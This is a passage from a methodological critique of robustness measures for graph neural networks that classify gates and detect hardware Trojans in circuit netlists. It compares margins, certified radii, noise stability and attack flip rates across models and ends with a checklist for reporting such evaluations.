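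The noise measure therefore adds almost nothing to the Jacobian norm in these models, and it doesn't show how often predictions change. Counting those changes in the same noisy runs would give the noise stability without extra queries, though very few predictions might change at this noise level.

Karn and colleagues recommend the margin and Jacobian norm partly because their relative errors are low. Relative error compares a computed measure with a finite-difference approximation, so a low value can show that the computation is accurate, but not that the measure predicts flips. The radius has a relative error of zero in all three Trojan tasks, where every reported value is 20 or 0, but a search that stopped at the same limit twice would also have an error of zero.

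### Whether the altered features describe a circuit

The features of a gate in the Trojan task include its type, its number of inputs, outputs and neighbours, and whether it connects to the outside of the circuit. PGD treats all of these as real numbers, so it can produce a gate that no circuit contains, such as one that is 70% AND and 30% XOR with 2.4 inputs.

The features also depend on one another. An extra output from one gate is an extra input to another, so changing one gate's connections also changes another's. In some feature sets, this dependence is even stronger. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), a study of how to represent netlists, counts the types of all gates within two steps of each gate, so replacing one gate changes the features of every gate within two steps of it.

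A budget of 5 also allows large changes. If each gate type has its own yes-or-no feature and nothing is rescaled, changing an AND gate into an XOR gate uses $\sqrt2$ of the budget. Adding three outputs also adds three neighbours, which brings the total to $\sqrt{2+9+9} \approx 4.5$. The result is a different gate in a different place in the circuit, so the original prediction may no longer be appropriate.

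Carlini and colleagues suggest counting changed entries when features are binary. They also note that in malware detection, keeping the change small matters less than keeping the malware working. Likewise, an altered infected circuit must still contain a working Trojan, and an altered clean circuit must still do its job. For example, a designer can replace an AND gate with a NAND gate followed by an inverter without changing what the circuit computes. A suitable radius would be the largest number of such replacements that never changes the prediction.

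Engineers can use software to check whether two netlists compute the same function. This is an advantage over citation networks, where Gosch and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether a change preserves the true class.

Realistic random changes are also available. In Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Circuit Netlists*, the same team altered wires to imitate real defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or an accidental connection between two wires. They wanted to detect the faults, but the same changes could serve as noise for a classifier whose answer should not depend on them.

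Real-valued changes make sense for some circuit properties. *CirSTAG* (2025) uses GNNs to study how sensitive circuits are to variations in gate size and capacitance, which can both change by small amounts. *Learning Structural Manipulability in Gate-Level Netlists Using Graph Neural Networks* (Karn and Sinanoglu, 2026) calculates a gate's structural flexibility from the layout of the netlist, such as the paths that pass through the gate. This score could help choose which gates to test, but it doesn't depend on the classifier under test, so it doesn't measure how fragile that classifier's predictions are.

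The Trojan and gate-type results can still show how steep the models are as mathematical functions, but not how many gates someone would have to change in a real netlist to hide a Trojan.

### Comparing the models

Karn and colleagues tested five models on gate types with the same attack settings. GraphSAINT, the only one not yet described here, trains on sampled pieces of a large graph.

| Model | Mean margin | Mean radius | Noise variation | Flip rate under attack |
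|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 3.68 | 0.02 | 0.055 | 30.7% |
| GraphSAINT | 8.69 | 1.67 | 0.279 | 35.7% |
| GAT | 6.47 | 4.14 | 0.078 | 38.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 6.29 | 2.55 | 0.112 | 39.6% |
| GIN | 9.85 | 2.45 | 0.185 | 47.3% |

If the margin and radius worked as expected, models with higher values would have lower flip rates. Spearman's rank correlation with the flip rate, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, would then be negative. Calculated from this table, it is +0.6 for both measures. For noise variation it is +0.4, which is the expected sign because higher values mean less stability.

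Five models are too few to prove much, since a random ranking would give a correlation of +0.6 or more about one time in six. The margin's correlation could have the wrong sign because of the scale of the logits. Dividing each mean margin by the mean Lipschitz constant changes the correlation to −0.2, which has the expected sign but is too weak to mean much. The radii are harder to explain. The GCN has the lowest flip rate, yet its radius is 80 to 200 times smaller than those of the other models, which suggests that the searches differed in some way.

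The Trojan results show that averages can hide large differences. HW2VEC, an existing GNN tool for hardware security, has almost the same Jacobian norm, Lipschitz constant and noise variation as the GCN when classifying single gates. Both have a reported radius of 20, and the mean margin is 6.5 for HW2VEC and 7.6 for the GCN. But the attack flipped 46.5% of HW2VEC's predictions and 84% of the GCN's. The GCN's mean margin combines clean gates at 0.86 with Trojan gates at 14.44, so it is not typical of either class. Flip rates and margins for each class might explain the difference between the models.

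Karn and colleagues are right that no single measure is enough, since a large margin can occur with a small radius, and noise stability can stay high when harmful changes are rare. The disagreements between measures in this study are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because search limits, units and calculation errors could have caused many of them. The paper names a public code repository, whose search settings and formulas could settle several of these questions.

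### Combined readings

In the table below, noise stability again means the probability that the prediction stays the same. A margin is high or low relative to the margins of other nodes in the same model. A radius is low if a change small enough to matter in the application flips the prediction. It is provisionally high if attacks have found no such change.

| Margin | Radius | Noise stability | What this suggests | Next test |
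|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | No sign of fragility yet | Try to certify the radius, and check that the model still responds to changes that alter the true class |
| High | High | Low | The noise probably moves the input further than the radius | Compare the noise's typical size with the radius, then repeat with weaker noise |
| High | Low | High | Harmful changes exist but are rare | Check whether the smallest known flip describes a realistic input |
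| High | Low | Low | The margin falls quickly, and its size may reflect only the scale of the logits | Divide the margin by the length of its gradient and rank the nodes again |
| Low | High | High | The outputs change slowly, the model ignores the altered inputs, or the attack failed | Increase the budget until predictions flip, and try an attack that doesn't use gradients |
| Low | High | Low | The radius may be too high because the search missed nearby flips | Find the noisy copy closest to the original that flips the prediction |
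| Low | Low | High | The input is near a boundary that the noise rarely crosses | Take more draws, and check that the noise is as strong as real errors |
| Low | Low | Low | The prediction is close to a tie and easy to change | Look for other evidence about the correct class before relying on the prediction |

The node-level Trojan results would fall in the first row if we accepted the reported radius. Certification at a radius of 20 would have failed for most gates, because the attack had already found flips within a stated budget of 5.

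Two quick tests can supplement the signs of a failed search described earlier. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the flip rate rises. They also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per input on a sample of inputs to look for flips that the attack missed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) automates part of this work with six indicators that detect problems in gradient-based attacks and a procedure for fixing them. The paper tests the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas.

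### What a report must state

Carlini and colleagues warn that following a checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. But without the following details, a reader can't tell what the three numbers mean:

- The model and data: the architecture, the accuracy on unchanged inputs, the number of examples in each class, and how they were selected. Ngo and colleagues also recommend averaging over several random splits of the data, and they used five splits with three training runs each.
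- The perturbation model: which features and edges may change, at which nodes, and how the features are scaled. The definition used by Liu and colleagues is a good template because it covers both edges and features.
- Realism: whether every altered input describes something that could exist, and why its true class should stay the same.
- The margin: whether it starts from the predicted or the true class, whether it uses logits or probabilities, whether calibration came first, and the low percentiles for each class.
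- The radius: its unit, whether each value is an upper bound, a lower bound or exact, the largest size searched, and the number of examples that reached this limit without a flip.
- The attack: the budget, step size, number of steps and restarts, and any noise added afterwards. The number of flips should appear next to the percentage, with results for several budgets.
- The noise measure: its formula, whether a high value means stable or unstable, the noise distribution and strength, the number of draws and a confidence interval.
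- Materials for checking: the code, the trained model and the smallest change found for each flipped prediction, so that others can run the model on it again.
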